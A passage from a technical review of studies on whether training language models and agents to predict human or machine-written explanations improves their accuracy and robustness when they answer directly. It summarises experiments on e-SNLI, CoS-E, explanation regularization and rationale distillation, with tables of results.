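The bottleneck model scored 70% and the model with the extra output scored 64%, the same as a similar model trained without language. On a text-editing task with descriptions written by people, the bottleneck model scored 76%, the model with the extra output 59%, and the model trained without language 62%. Taken alone, these results suggest that language helps only when the model uses it at test time.

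Even the bottleneck model had to search through many descriptions to benefit from language. In the text-editing task, it scored 80% on validation questions when it chose among 100 descriptions, but only 66% when it had one, the same as the model that had never learned from language.

*Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification* (Mu, Liang and Goodman, 2019) suggested why the extra output had failed. Andreas and colleagues had used separate encoders for the example pictures and the picture to be judged, and only the first had learned to predict language. The second encoder then overfitted. This would be expected if explanations act through shared weights, because an important part of the decision used weights that the descriptions never trained.

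Mu and colleagues used the same encoder to turn every picture into a list of numbers, and trained the model to predict a concept's description from the average over that concept's pictures. At test time they dropped the language output and compared each new picture with the average of the examples. They tested this on the same kind of shape puzzles and on photographs of birds, where the model was given one example each of five unfamiliar species and had to tell them apart.

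| Test accuracy (%) | No language | Model writes a description at test time | Model predicts descriptions in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60.59 | 66.60 | 67.29 |
| Birds | 57.97 | 53.96 | 61.24 |

The 95% confidence intervals were about ±1 point. Training on descriptions gave gains of 6.7 and 3.3 points over no language, but on birds the bottleneck did worse than no language. It had to write descriptions after training on relatively few, and some of what it wrote was wrong. On shapes, training on descriptions helped even more when the visual network learned from scratch, adding 12.3 points for a small network and 10.0 for a deeper one.

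The content of the descriptions mattered here too. When Mu and colleagues paired descriptions with the wrong tasks, the bird model did no better than one trained without language, and the shape model did worse. Scrambling the words within each description hurt the bird model but made little difference to the shape model, which could apparently learn a spatial relation from the pictures once the words identified the relevant shapes. Like the property explanations, these texts describe what something looks like rather than give reasons for an answer.

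### A null result with a different kind of explanation

In *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations* (2020), Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues reported a less encouraging result from a two-player arithmetic game. A learner played against an agent that planned its moves by searching ahead and could explain them. Each explanation gave the difference in reward between the agent's move and each of up to three alternatives. The explanations were numerical, although Tulli and colleagues note that a template could turn them into sentences.

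Tulli and colleagues compared learners that received explanations, demonstrations, both or neither, with 100 runs per condition and the same total number of examples in each. They expected either kind of teaching to speed up learning and both together to help most. Learners with explanations needed the fewest examples to win a majority of games, but adding demonstrations brought no further improvement. The researchers concluded that, overall, the data did not confirm their hypothesis.

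Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these explanations failed because they did not describe the abstract structure of the game. The learner's design may matter even more. It stored a separate value for each combination of situation and move, and it treated explanations as ordinary experience when updating those values. It never had to predict an explanation, and it had no shared weights through which a reason learned in one situation could affect its behavior in a new one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that learn to predict explanations.

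### Does the effect survive without trial and error?

Language models learn mostly by predicting existing text, without choosing actions and seeing what happens. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the odd-one-out experiments with agents that learned only by imitating an expert. The agents also predicted explanations during training and, as before, received none at test time.

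Agents trained to predict explanations learned the wand task and could use the wand on combinations of features they had not seen. They also handled episodes in which all three features had the harder, paired arrangement, although training episodes had at most two such features. Agents that didn't predict explanations learned and generalized less well, even though the expert's actions already showed them what to do.

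The experiment with confounded features, run with three seeds per condition, gave the same pattern as before. Passive learners trained to explain shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and the other groups likewise followed the features they had learned to explain. Explanations can therefore determine which rule an agent learns without reinforcement learning or feedback on the agent's own mistakes.

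The same paper includes an experiment on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but explanations were present at test time. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could solve episodes where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. It also wrote its own explanations and reasoning as it went, and its weights never changed. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of explanations that appear only in training.

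Research on robots comes closer to the case of a language model that learns with reasoning and then works without it. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) examined robot policies that write out their reasoning before they act. In simulation, policies trained with this reasoning could skip it at test time to run faster and still keep the improvement. Tests with real robots supported the approach. The experiments compared three possible reasons for the improvement: better internal representations, an easier order of learning, and the extra computation that written reasoning allows.

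### What carries over to language models

The agents in *Tell me why!* knew no language when training began. They had to learn the meanings of "triangle" and "striped" along with the task, through many repetitions of similar sentences. Some of their gains may have come from learning to distinguish shapes and textures at all, which a pretrained language model may not need to learn. But a model that already understands the explanations might also learn from far fewer of them. These experiments don't show which difference matters more.

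The explanations were also unusually good because the environment had access to the correct feature and could generate a true sentence for each choice the agent made. Teacher models and human annotators make mistakes and may be unable to identify the real reason for an answer. Lampinen and colleagues expect that other settings would often require human annotation, because pretrained models may lack knowledge of a task's causal structure.

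Some evidence suggests that language doesn't have to be so tidy. Crowdworkers wrote the bird descriptions while looking at individual photographs. Mu and colleagues pooled these descriptions by species, so some included details that were true of only one bird. Twenty descriptions per species were enough for the gain of 3.3 points, and adding more helped little.

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, trained agents on many related tasks and had them predict representations of the task descriptions. Agents trained with human-written descriptions behaved more like humans than agents trained with synthetic ones. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the abstract concepts in human descriptions, though more humanlike behavior doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

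The order of acting and explaining may also limit the comparison. An agent predicts a property explanation before it chooses, using the same memory it uses to select actions, so the features it has to describe are available when it acts. A reward explanation comes after a choice, like the rationale in answer-first training. But in the wand task another trial follows, and the agent needs the feature named in the explanation to make its next choice.

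An answer-first language model usually finishes an example when it finishes the rationale. While writing the rationale, it can look back at the question and work out a reason that it didn't use to answer. Predicting the rationale may still improve its answers, but it puts less pressure on the model to work out the reason before it answers.

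## Did human-written explanations make text classifiers more accurate or more robust?

Long before the experiments with agents, researchers trained text classifiers, which sort writing into categories such as positive and negative reviews, on human explanations. Most of this research was done between 2007 and about 2023 on models much smaller than current ones, so its figures may not hold for a 2026 model. But its comparisons are often cleaner than later ones, because these classifiers wrote nothing before answering unless someone built them to.

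### Marking the decisive words

In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko published a set of film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the passages that supported each label. One positive review mentions that critics found the film unfunny and dreadfully boring. The annotator skipped those words and marked "they couldn't be more wrong" and "this is one to see". A classifier that only counted negative words might get this review wrong. The highlights identify better evidence, but they don't explain how it supports the label.

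In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on these reviews. They compared training on labels alone with two ways of also using the highlights. One penalized the model when its attention (the weights that determine how much it draws on each word) differed from the highlights. The other added a second output that predicted which words the annotators had marked. At test time, the model received only the review. The table shows accuracy in percent for three training set sizes.

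| | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Attention pushed towards the highlights | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| Highlights as a second output | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |

A classifier trained with the attention penalty on 600 reviews did slightly better than one trained on 1,200 reviews with labels alone. The gain from the penalty shrank from 6.0 points to 2.9 when the training set doubled, which fits the idea that highlights mainly show which words matter. Training the classifier to predict the same highlights as a second output helped much less, and didn't help at all with 600 reviews.

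### From highlights to sentences

Highlights don't show how the marked words relate to each other. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) point out that marking "person" and "woman" doesn't show whether a model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman. They therefore had 6,325 crowdworkers write explanations for SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, one worker explained that "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" because holding a stick implies using hands.

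In their main model, a shared network turned the two sentences into one list of numbers. A classifier chose the label from that list, and another component then wrote an explanation from the list and the label. The label never depended on the explanation, so this model's accuracy measures direct answering. Over five random seeds, it averaged 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same classifier trained without explanations. The standard deviation was about 0.25 points in each case, five times the difference.

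Later papers make this null result look more like a loss. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a drop of less than 1%, which is accurate but could suggest a drop much larger than the actual 0.05 points. *LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) puts the loss from training the two outputs jointly at about 2 points. The original paper reports a loss of that size only for a different design, which scored between 81.6% and 81.7%. In that design, the model wrote an explanation first and then chose the label from the explanation alone. Because the model had to write explanations at test time, this loss isn't evidence against training on explanations that are absent at test time.

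The null result is also only weak evidence that explanations are useless, because the model had not learned to explain well. Camburu and colleagues chose its settings for label accuracy. When they graded its output on the first 100 test pairs, only about 35% of the explanations that accompanied a correct label were correct. A better network trained only to write explanations reached 64%. If learning to explain affects a model's labels through shared weights, a model that explains badly may have learned little that could affect them.

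Explanations did make the shared network slightly more useful for other tasks. Camburu and colleagues froze it and trained simple classifiers on its output for ten such tasks. Training on explanations gave significantly better results than label-only training on four tasks and significantly worse results on one. A control network, trained to reproduce the two input sentences instead of writing an explanation, was worse on six and better on two. The content of the explanations therefore seems to have mattered.

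Rajani and colleagues collected explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and called the result CoS-E. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

In one condition, BERT received the question, the human explanation and an answer choice during training, but only the question and the choice during testing. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.5% on the 950 development questions of the first version of the dataset. On the test set of a harder version, with five choices instead of three, it rose from 56.7% to 58.2%. A gain of 1.7 points on 950 questions is about 16 more correct answers, and the paper gives a single figure for each condition, so chance could account for much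 of the gain. The similar gain on both versions makes a small real effect more plausible.

When the model also received human explanations at test time, it scored 89.8% on the same development questions. In the terms of Bokov and colleagues, the explanations had a potential of 26 points, of which the model kept 1.7 when tested without them. The 26 points are inflated because the people who wrote the explanations knew the correct answer, and 58% of the explanations contained it. This may also be why so little of the benefit remained, since during training the model could often find the answer in the explanation without learning much about the question.

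The best-known result from this paper depends on explanations provided at test time. Rajani and colleagues trained a language model to write an explanation for each new question. With these explanations, the classifier scored 72.6% on the first version. On the harder version it scored 55.7%, one point below the model with no explanations and 2.5 points below the model that had explanations only in training.

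WT5 (Narang et al., 2020) replaced the separate classifier with a text-to-text model that writes the label and the explanation as a single output. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) compared a T5 model trained jointly in this way with one trained only to predict labels, averaging three runs of each. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones.

| Study | Task | Use of explanations in training | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) |
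|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | SNLI | Second output | 84.01 | 83.96 |
| Rajani and colleagues | CommonsenseQA, three choices | Extra input | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| Rajani and colleagues | CommonsenseQA, five choices | Extra input | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz | SNLI | Same output as the label | 90.81 | 90.91 |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz | CommonsenseQA, three choices | Same output as the label | 65.05 | 64.11 |
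| Jang and Lukasiewicz | CommonsenseQA, five choices | Same output as the label | 57.74 | 53.43 |

The 4.3-point drop in the last row is the largest change in the table. The explanation's many tokens may have outweighed the label in the training loss. Camburu and colleagues anticipated this problem and weighted the label loss at 0.6 and the explanation loss at 0.4. CommonsenseQA also has fewer than 10,000 training questions, so it had far fewer labels to learn from than SNLI.

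Jang and Lukasiewicz recommend that models predict first and then explain, but their system uses two separately trained models. The explanations never affect the predictor's weights, so its good accuracy is the accuracy of label-only training. Jang and Lukasiewicz also report that joint models did worse when only 10% or 30% of the examples had explanations. Those joint models couldn't use the examples without explanations, so they trained on fewer labels, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explaining.

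### Inputs, targets and priors

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, by Hase and Bansal, sorts these methods by where the explanation enters the learning problem. Training looks for the weights θ that are most probable given the data:

θ̂ = argmax p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

An explanation can be added to the inputs X, as in CoS-E, or to the target outputs Y, as in e-SNLI and WT5. It can also change the prior over the weights, p(θ), by making some settings of the weights more plausible than others, as a penalty on attention to unmarked words does.

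In principle, explanations can have the same effect in different roles. Suppose a model has a single weight, the slope of a line through some points. A teacher who wants a steeper line could add a suitable point to the training data or tell the learner in advance to favor steep slopes, and the learner would end up with the same line. Hase and Bansal caution that nobody has shown this equivalence for neural language models. In practice the role seems to matter, since the same highlights in the film reviews helped more as a prior than as a target.

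Hase and Bansal reviewed four papers that used written explanations as training targets, including those on e-SNLI and WT5, and found that none reported better task performance. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its answers. They suggest this happens because a pretrained model may already contain the information in the explanation or be able to infer it from the question.

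They used an artificial task to test the case where explanations do contain new information. Each example is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on which of two numbers occurs more often. The first number in the list is a code for two possible pairs to count, and the second selects one of them. An explanation gives the meaning of the code, for instance that 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). A model that could look up explanations from other examples scored above 95%, while models without explanations stayed below 65%.

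The same look-up method did not improve results on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between entities. These models had explanations in their input at test time, so the experiments don't measure a training-only effect, but they help to interpret the null results above. The explanation of one code applies to every list with that code, while an explanation that holding a stick occupies the hands applies to very few other sentence pairs, and a pretrained model has probably learned it already.

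### How well a student imitates a teacher

Pruthi and colleagues proposed measuring an explanation's value by its effect on a student. In their example, an applicant tries to predict a university's admissions decisions by studying past applications and their outcomes. The committee might also give a reason for each outcome. If the reasons are good, they should help the applicant predict decisions more accurately on new applications, which come without reasons.

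Let f_T be the teacher's decision rule and f_S the student's. The student's simulation accuracy is the share of new cases on which the two agree:

A(f_S, f_T) = E[ 1{ f_S(x) = f_T(x) } ]

The value of explanations is the simulation accuracy of a student trained with them minus that of a student trained without them. Simulation accuracy is how often the student's answers match the teacher's, so a student can score well by copying the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher is a person whose labels count as correct, simulation accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. The highlights in the film reviews raised simulation accuracy by 6.0 points for a student trained on 600 reviews with an attention penalty.

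The explanations have to be absent at test time because they could otherwise leak the answer. A teacher could highlight the first word of every negative review and the second word of every positive one, and a student who had the highlights would predict every label without learning anything useful. The teacher could also give the student all its weights as an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues limit this by allowing only explanations that people can understand and by using students with different architectures.

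They applied the measure to seven automatic methods that score how much each word influenced a classifier. Students learned most from explanations based on attention and from integrated gradients, which adds up each word's influence as the input changes gradually from blank to complete. They learned least from simple gradient maps and from LIME, which fits a simpler model around each prediction. The rankings agreed moderately or strongly across different students and ways of learning.

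The size of the benefit still depends on the student. The same human highlights added 6.0 points with one training method and subtracted 0.3 with the other, so a low score may only mean that the student couldn't use the explanation. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) builds on the measure and optimizes explanations for teaching. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that Pruthi and colleagues got significantly different results when their students were people. Explanations that work well for teaching a model may therefore work poorly for a human reader, and vice versa.

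### Spurious cues and unfamiliar text

A classifier can be accurate on familiar data by relying on spurious cues. In SNLI, where the task is to label how the second sentence of a pair relates to the first, words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in second sentences that contradict the first. Earlier research had found that a model given only the second sentence could still get 67% of the labels right. Training on explanations might discourage models from relying on these cues, because they don't help much in writing an explanation. When Camburu and colleagues gave a model only the second sentence of each pair, it predicted 66 of the first 100 test labels correctly but wrote fewer than seven correct explanations.

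Training on explanations didn't make their joint model more robust. They tested it without further training on two other collections of sentence pairs. Accuracy rose from 53.27% to 53.54% on SICK-E and from 57.00% to 57.16% on MultiNLI, well within the variation between seeds. A network can apparently predict the label from the cue and generate the explanation from something else.

The more encouraging results come from explanation regularization, which pushes the words that most influence a model's answer to match those that people consider important. The attention penalty on the film reviews is one version. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, examined the method systematically and gave the loss as

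L = L_task + λ · Φ(r̂, r)

L_task is the loss on the labels, r̂ lists the importance of each word to the model, and r is the human marking, with 1 for important words and 0 for the rest. Φ measures the difference between r̂ and r, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a person marks "plot" and "drags" in "The plot drags", and the model's importance scores for the three words are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, the mean absolute error, one choice for Φ, is (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.73. If training moves the scores to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the error falls to about 0.13.

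Joshi and colleagues tried three ways of calculating the model's scores and six choices of Φ, and ran each combination with three seeds. They trained sentiment classifiers on SST, a set of short film reviews, and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and the long film reviews collected by Zaidan and colleagues. For sentence pairs, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy for the reviews and F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, for MultiNLI.

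| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 46.15 |
| Gradient scores, mean absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 52.41 |
| Gradient scores, correct ranking only | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 55.26 |
| Learned scores, cross-entropy | 94.05 | 86.37 | 83.55 | 74.67 | 40.94 |

No version was significantly better than label-only training on familiar data, but the version in the second row gained 1.3 to 6.3 points on unfamiliar data. This is consistent with the idea that explanations help a model choose among rules that all fit the training labels.

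But the gains were inconsistent. The version in the third row, which only requires marked words to outrank unmarked ones, did best on MultiNLI and lost more than five points on the long film reviews. The last version did worse than label-only training on every unfamiliar dataset. Results also varied greatly between seeds. On the long film reviews, the standard deviation was 6.8 points for label-only training and 14.5 for the last version, so these differences may be partly noise.

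The statistical tests checked only for improvements, so they couldn't detect a significant loss. Testing eighteen versions on four unfamiliar datasets makes 72 comparisons, and about four of these would be significant by chance at the 5% threshold if the method had no effect. Joshi and colleagues chose the version in the second row for their later experiments by its score on familiar development data, which makes its result more credible than that of a version picked after seeing the results on the unfamiliar datasets.

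They also used contrast sets, in which small edits change the correct answer, for instance by turning praise into criticism. A model that relies on a spurious cue tends to misclassify the edited copies. On film reviews from IMDb, the second version classified a review and all its edited copies correctly in 81.5% of cases, up from 73.9%. On sentence pairs, accuracy on the edited copies rose from 43.7% to 52.0%, but the share of cases in which both the original and its copies were correct rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

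Joshi and colleagues replaced the highlights for individual examples with a general list of emotionally loaded words, marking every word on the list as important. With gradient scores and mean absolute error, this gave 95.8% on the long film reviews, as good as individual highlights. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning that sentiment words matter, rather than from learning why each review has its label. The list did less well on functional tests, which use artificial sentences to check specific skills such as handling negation or typing errors. Only one of the versions that used the list beat label-only training on these tests.

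Adding more highlights didn't always help. Accuracy on the long film reviews averaged 92.4% when a random 5% of the training examples had highlights, 86.2% with 15%, and 89.8% with 50%. Label-only training also reached 89.8%. Choosing the 5% by the model's own importance scores raised accuracy to 96.5%. On the functional tests, highlights helped only when every training example had them.

Highlighting may be a better use of annotators' time than labelling when time is short. Annotators took about 110 seconds to highlight an example that already had a label and about 141 seconds to label a new one. Joshi and colleagues found that, when they started from 1,000 labelled examples, 30 minutes of highlighting (about 16 examples) improved performance on unfamiliar reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling (about 615). But small batches of new labels made the model slightly worse at first, possibly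 because the new annotators judged differently from the original ones, and this initial drop makes highlighting look better than it otherwise might. With 48 hours of annotation, new labels improved the model more than highlights did.

All of these robustness gains came from using highlights to penalize the model's importance scores. Joshi and colleagues left written explanations to future research, and the transfer results on e-SNLI give little reason to think that using written explanations as training targets would also improve robustness.

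*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the student-teacher test to written explanations. One small student model trained only on the answers of a teacher, a question-answering model, while another also trained on the teacher's explanations. The researchers then measured how well each student predicted the teacher's answers to altered questions. They compared the results with those of a second test, in which a judge model receives the explanation in its prompt. For explanations that put word-importance scores into template sentences, the two tests agreed weakly or gave opposite results, so an explanation that helps a model reading it may not help a model that has only trained on it. The teacher's explanations were machine-made, so the study does not show how much human-written ones would improve a current model's direct answers.

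## How much do machine-written rationales help a model that answers directly?

Human explanations are slow and expensive to collect, and classifiers that learned to write them seldom gave better answers. A large language model can instead write a rationale for every example in a training set. Hsieh and colleagues introduced a version of this method that several later studies copied or modified.

### Distilling step by step

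The teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For each task, it received about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer, and then continued the pattern for the training questions. The students were T5 models with 220 million, 770 million or 11 billion parameters. The training procedure added the losses for a student's two outputs, the answer and the rationale:

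L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

λ sets how much weight the rationale gets in training. The students answered directly at test time, so comparing them with students trained only on labels measures the effect of using rationales only in training.

Hsieh and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, a small set of arithmetic word problems called SVAMP, and two collections of sentence pairs, e-SNLI and ANLI. ANLI is the harder of the two collections because people wrote its pairs to fool earlier models. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the 220-million-parameter student, including a version that learned from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter teacher.

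| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Labels and GPT-NeoX rationales | 89.12 | 48.15 | 63.25 | 63.00 |
| Labels and PaLM rationales | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

PaLM's rationales added six points on ANLI and between one and three on the other datasets. The weaker teacher's rationales gave most of that benefit on three datasets but very little on arithmetic. These are single figures with no measure of variation between runs, so the gains of about one point are less certain than the gain on ANLI.

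The savings in data look more impressive. With rationales, the student needed only 12.5% of the e-SNLI training examples to beat a label-only student trained on all of them, a saving of 87.5%. The savings were 75% on ANLI, 25% on CommonsenseQA and 20% on SVAMP. But a large saving doesn't imply a large gain in accuracy. Rationales added 1.1 points on both e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA, despite the very different savings. When extra labels barely improve accuracy, it can take many of them to match even a small gain from rationales.

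The 770-million-parameter student also beat PaLM on ANLI with 80% of the training data, while a student of the same size trained only on labels struggled to beat PaLM with all of the data. PaLM had seen only a few examples of the task, so much of the student's advantage may come from ordinary training on one task.

Hsieh and colleagues also tried rationale-first training, which scored 43.50 on ANLI and 61.37 on CommonsenseQA, slightly below label-only training on both. They took this as support for keeping the two outputs separate. However, the rationale-first student had to write a rationale before each answer at test time, so it differed from the label-only student in both training and testing.

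*ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) cites the method in support of a different design, a classifier for the intent behind toxic messages. In training, the classifier's input is a message followed by a teacher's rationale, but in use it receives the message alone. The paper acknowledges this mismatch. Hsieh and colleagues' student models never received a rationale as input, so their results are little evidence for this design, which is closer to the one that gained 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA with human explanations.

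### Linking the answer to the rationale

A student that learns two tasks side by side may learn them almost independently. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, tried to link them more closely. Let V be the student's internal representation when it predicts the answer, and Z its representation when it writes the rationale. Their mutual information is

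I(Z; V) = E[ log( p(v | z) / p(v) ) ]

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If each variable were a fair coin flip, the mutual information would be one bit if the two flips always matched and zero if they were independent.

Chen and colleagues added a third term to the loss. For both the answer request and the rationale request, the method records the highest score the student gives each vocabulary word at any position. The new term penalizes differences between the two resulting lists. The answer and rationale losses each had a weight of 0.5, and the new term had a weight of 0.1.

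With this term, the 220-million-parameter student scored 51.20 on ANLI, 63.88 on CommonsenseQA and 68.00 on SVAMP, between 0.6 and 2.5 points more than with the original method. On e-SNLI the score was practically the same. (The paper's figures for the original method at this size are identical to the published ones, so they don't amount to an independent replication.)

With the original method, a student with 60 million parameters gained 0.9 points on ANLI (instead of 6.0), 0.1 on CommonsenseQA and 3.0 on SVAMP. The new term raised these gains to 1.7, 0.7 and 7.5. A very small model may have trouble learning to explain at all, in which case explanations can do little to improve its answers.

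The theory gives only loose support for the new term. The derivation maximizes an upper bound on the mutual information, which doesn't guarantee that the mutual information itself rises. How the outputs were linked also mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues used KL divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, the score on ANLI fell to 42.00, below label-only training.

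When PaLM's less reliable answers replaced the correct labels, the original method's scores fell by about seven points, to 82.65 on e-SNLI and 42.80 on ANLI. Both scores are below those of a student trained on correct labels without rationales, so correct labels helped more than rationales on these tasks.

Good answers also didn't depend closely on good rationales. GPT-4 graded the students' rationales on samples of 50 test questions. Under the original method, rationale quality correlated significantly with answer correctness on CommonsenseQA but not on the other three datasets. With the new term, the correlation was also significant on SVAMP. The samples are small, but they suggest that a student can improve its answers without learning to justify each one well.

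### A larger test in Chinese

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of training on the same rationales. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo wrote the rationales for 34 Chinese datasets, which cover 11 kinds of language-understanding task. The researchers trained Qwen1.5-Chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their main comparison uses 15 datasets from five of the tasks, with a separate model for each task and three random seeds.

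They tested label-only training (Label-Only), answer-first training (Explain), and two separate-target methods, Mix and Align. Mix draws answer examples and rationale examples at random and averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch. Align puts the answer and the rationale for the same question in the same batch, averages the loss over each kind of example separately, and adds the two averages. Align's loss is close to the one Hsieh and colleagues used.

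The table gives average scores under direct answering.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Only | 73.39 | 80.55 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Explain | 68.09 | 75.44 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Mix | 70.47 | 77.96 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Align | 77.03 | 83.49 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

The same rationales lowered the smallest model's score by 5.3 points with Explain and raised it by 3.6 points with Align. Both effects shrank as the models grew. At 7 billion parameters, Align raised the score by only 0.3 points.

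The gains behind these averages varied widely by task. At 1.8 billion parameters, Align added 8.6 points on reading comprehension that requires common sense but only 0.3 on topic classification, where label-only training already scored 93.4.

### How a long rationale can drown out the label

Shi and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to the way training averages the loss over tokens. Suppose the label is one token and the rationale is 60. If all 61 tokens count equally, the label gets about 1.6% of the weight. If training averages the label loss and the rationale loss separately and weights them equally, the label gets half.

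If the model's probability for the correct label rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss on the label itself falls by 0.59.

| Loss | Effect of this improvement on the total | Effect of making every rationale token about 1% likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | −0.59 | none |
| Average over all 61 tokens | −0.0096 | −0.0098 |
| Half label, half rationale | −0.29 | −0.005 |

When the loss is a single average over the rationale and the answer, a large improvement in the answer reduces it no more than a tiny improvement in the rationale's wording, so training will mostly improve the wording. The rationale may still teach the model something useful about the task, but the model gets so little direct practice at answering that its accuracy can end up lower than if it had never seen the rationale. Raising the learning rate wouldn't fix this, because it would scale up the updates from both parts together.

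The results partly fit this account. At every model size, Explain lost most on the common-sense reading task, which has by far the longest rationales. At 7 billion parameters, it lost 12.1 points on that task and no more than 3.3 on any other. But this is only one task, and it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to rationale length.

Shi and colleagues also varied the weight of the label in Align, with the rationale making up the rest.

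| Weight of the label | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rationale-first training) | 25.60 | 50.15 | 64.06 |
| 0.25 | 75.60 | 81.65 | 88.09 |
| 0.5 | 77.17 | 83.67 | 88.72 |
| 0.75 | 76.71 | 83.07 | 88.60 |
| 1 (Label-Only) | 73.39 | 80.55 | 88.51 |

Equal weights gave the best average at all three sizes. With a label weight of 0.25, the two smaller models still did better than with label-only training, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points.

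The first row also gives direct-answering scores for rationale-first training, which the main comparison leaves out. Before this training, the three models scored 24.00, 42.21 and 62.87, so rationale-first training hardly improved the direct answers of the smallest and largest models. When the same kinds of model could write out their reasoning first, they scored 61.25, 67.95 and 80.02. They had learned to do the tasks, but mostly in a way that required the written rationale. Some of the low scores may also come from models failing to answer in the requested format.

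The Align models with equal weights appear in both tables, and their averages differ by 0.1 to 0.2 points. This is a rough estimate of the noise, and it makes the 0.3-point gain at 7 billion parameters look fragile. In the second set of results, the 7-billion-parameter Align model does slightly worse than label-only training on stance detection, although Shi and colleagues describe Align as consistently better.

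Align's success may have causes other than its separate losses. Align also puts each answer in the same batch as its rationale, which Mix doesn't do, so the two methods differ in both their losses and their batching. The main text says the rationale target is the rationale alone, but an appendix says it is the rationale followed by the label. If the appendix is right, Align models were trained on each answer twice. Either way, they trained on two sequences per question, while label-only models trained on one, for the same number of passes through the data. The study had no control with irrelevant or shuffled rationales, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rationales' content.

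### Tasks the model had not trained on

If explanations help a model choose among rules that fit the training labels, they should help more on unfamiliar tasks. Shi and colleagues tested this by training each model on all but one kind of task and testing it on the one left out, again with direct answering. In each cell, the first figure is for label-only training and the second is for Align.

| Task left out of training | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B |
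|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 28.2 → 39.4 | 63.9 → 68.0 | 80.8 → 81.4 |
| Stance detection | 44.5 → 51.0 | 67.8 → 74.3 | 87.0 → 89.4 |
| Chinese linguistics | 26.9 → 41.1 | 43.5 → 47.1 | 52.4 → 53.2 |
| Common-sense reading | 43.6 → 44.2 | 56.7 → 59.2 | 72.6 → 73.1 |

Rationales added an average of 8.1, 4.2 and 1.1 points at the three sizes. When the models had trained on these same four tasks, the gains were 4.4, 3.6 and 0.3. The benefit was larger on unfamiliar tasks, as predicted, although label-only models also scored lower there and had more room to improve.

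This evidence comes from a single run per condition, and the pattern doesn't hold in every case. On common-sense reading, the smallest model gained 6.2 points when it trained on the task and only 0.6 when it didn't. The tasks were also not entirely new, since a model that had never trained on ordinary reading comprehension had still trained on the common-sense version.

Shi and colleagues point out that the 7-billion-parameter Align model beat an untuned 72-billion-parameter model on reading comprehension and stance detection. But the label-only model also beat the larger model on reading comprehension (80.8 against 80.0), and Align's lead on stance detection was 0.2 points.

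### A comparison on newer models

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, 2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on seven English tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark. Each model had two heads, final layers that turn its internal state into an output. One head chose the label, and the other learned to predict, token by token, the question, a rationale written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the label.

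The first head used the model's internal state at the last token of the question, before the rationale began, so the rationale could affect the label only by changing the model's weights during training. At test time, Xu and colleagues ignored the second head. This made the models 96 to 142 times faster than when they wrote out their reasoning.

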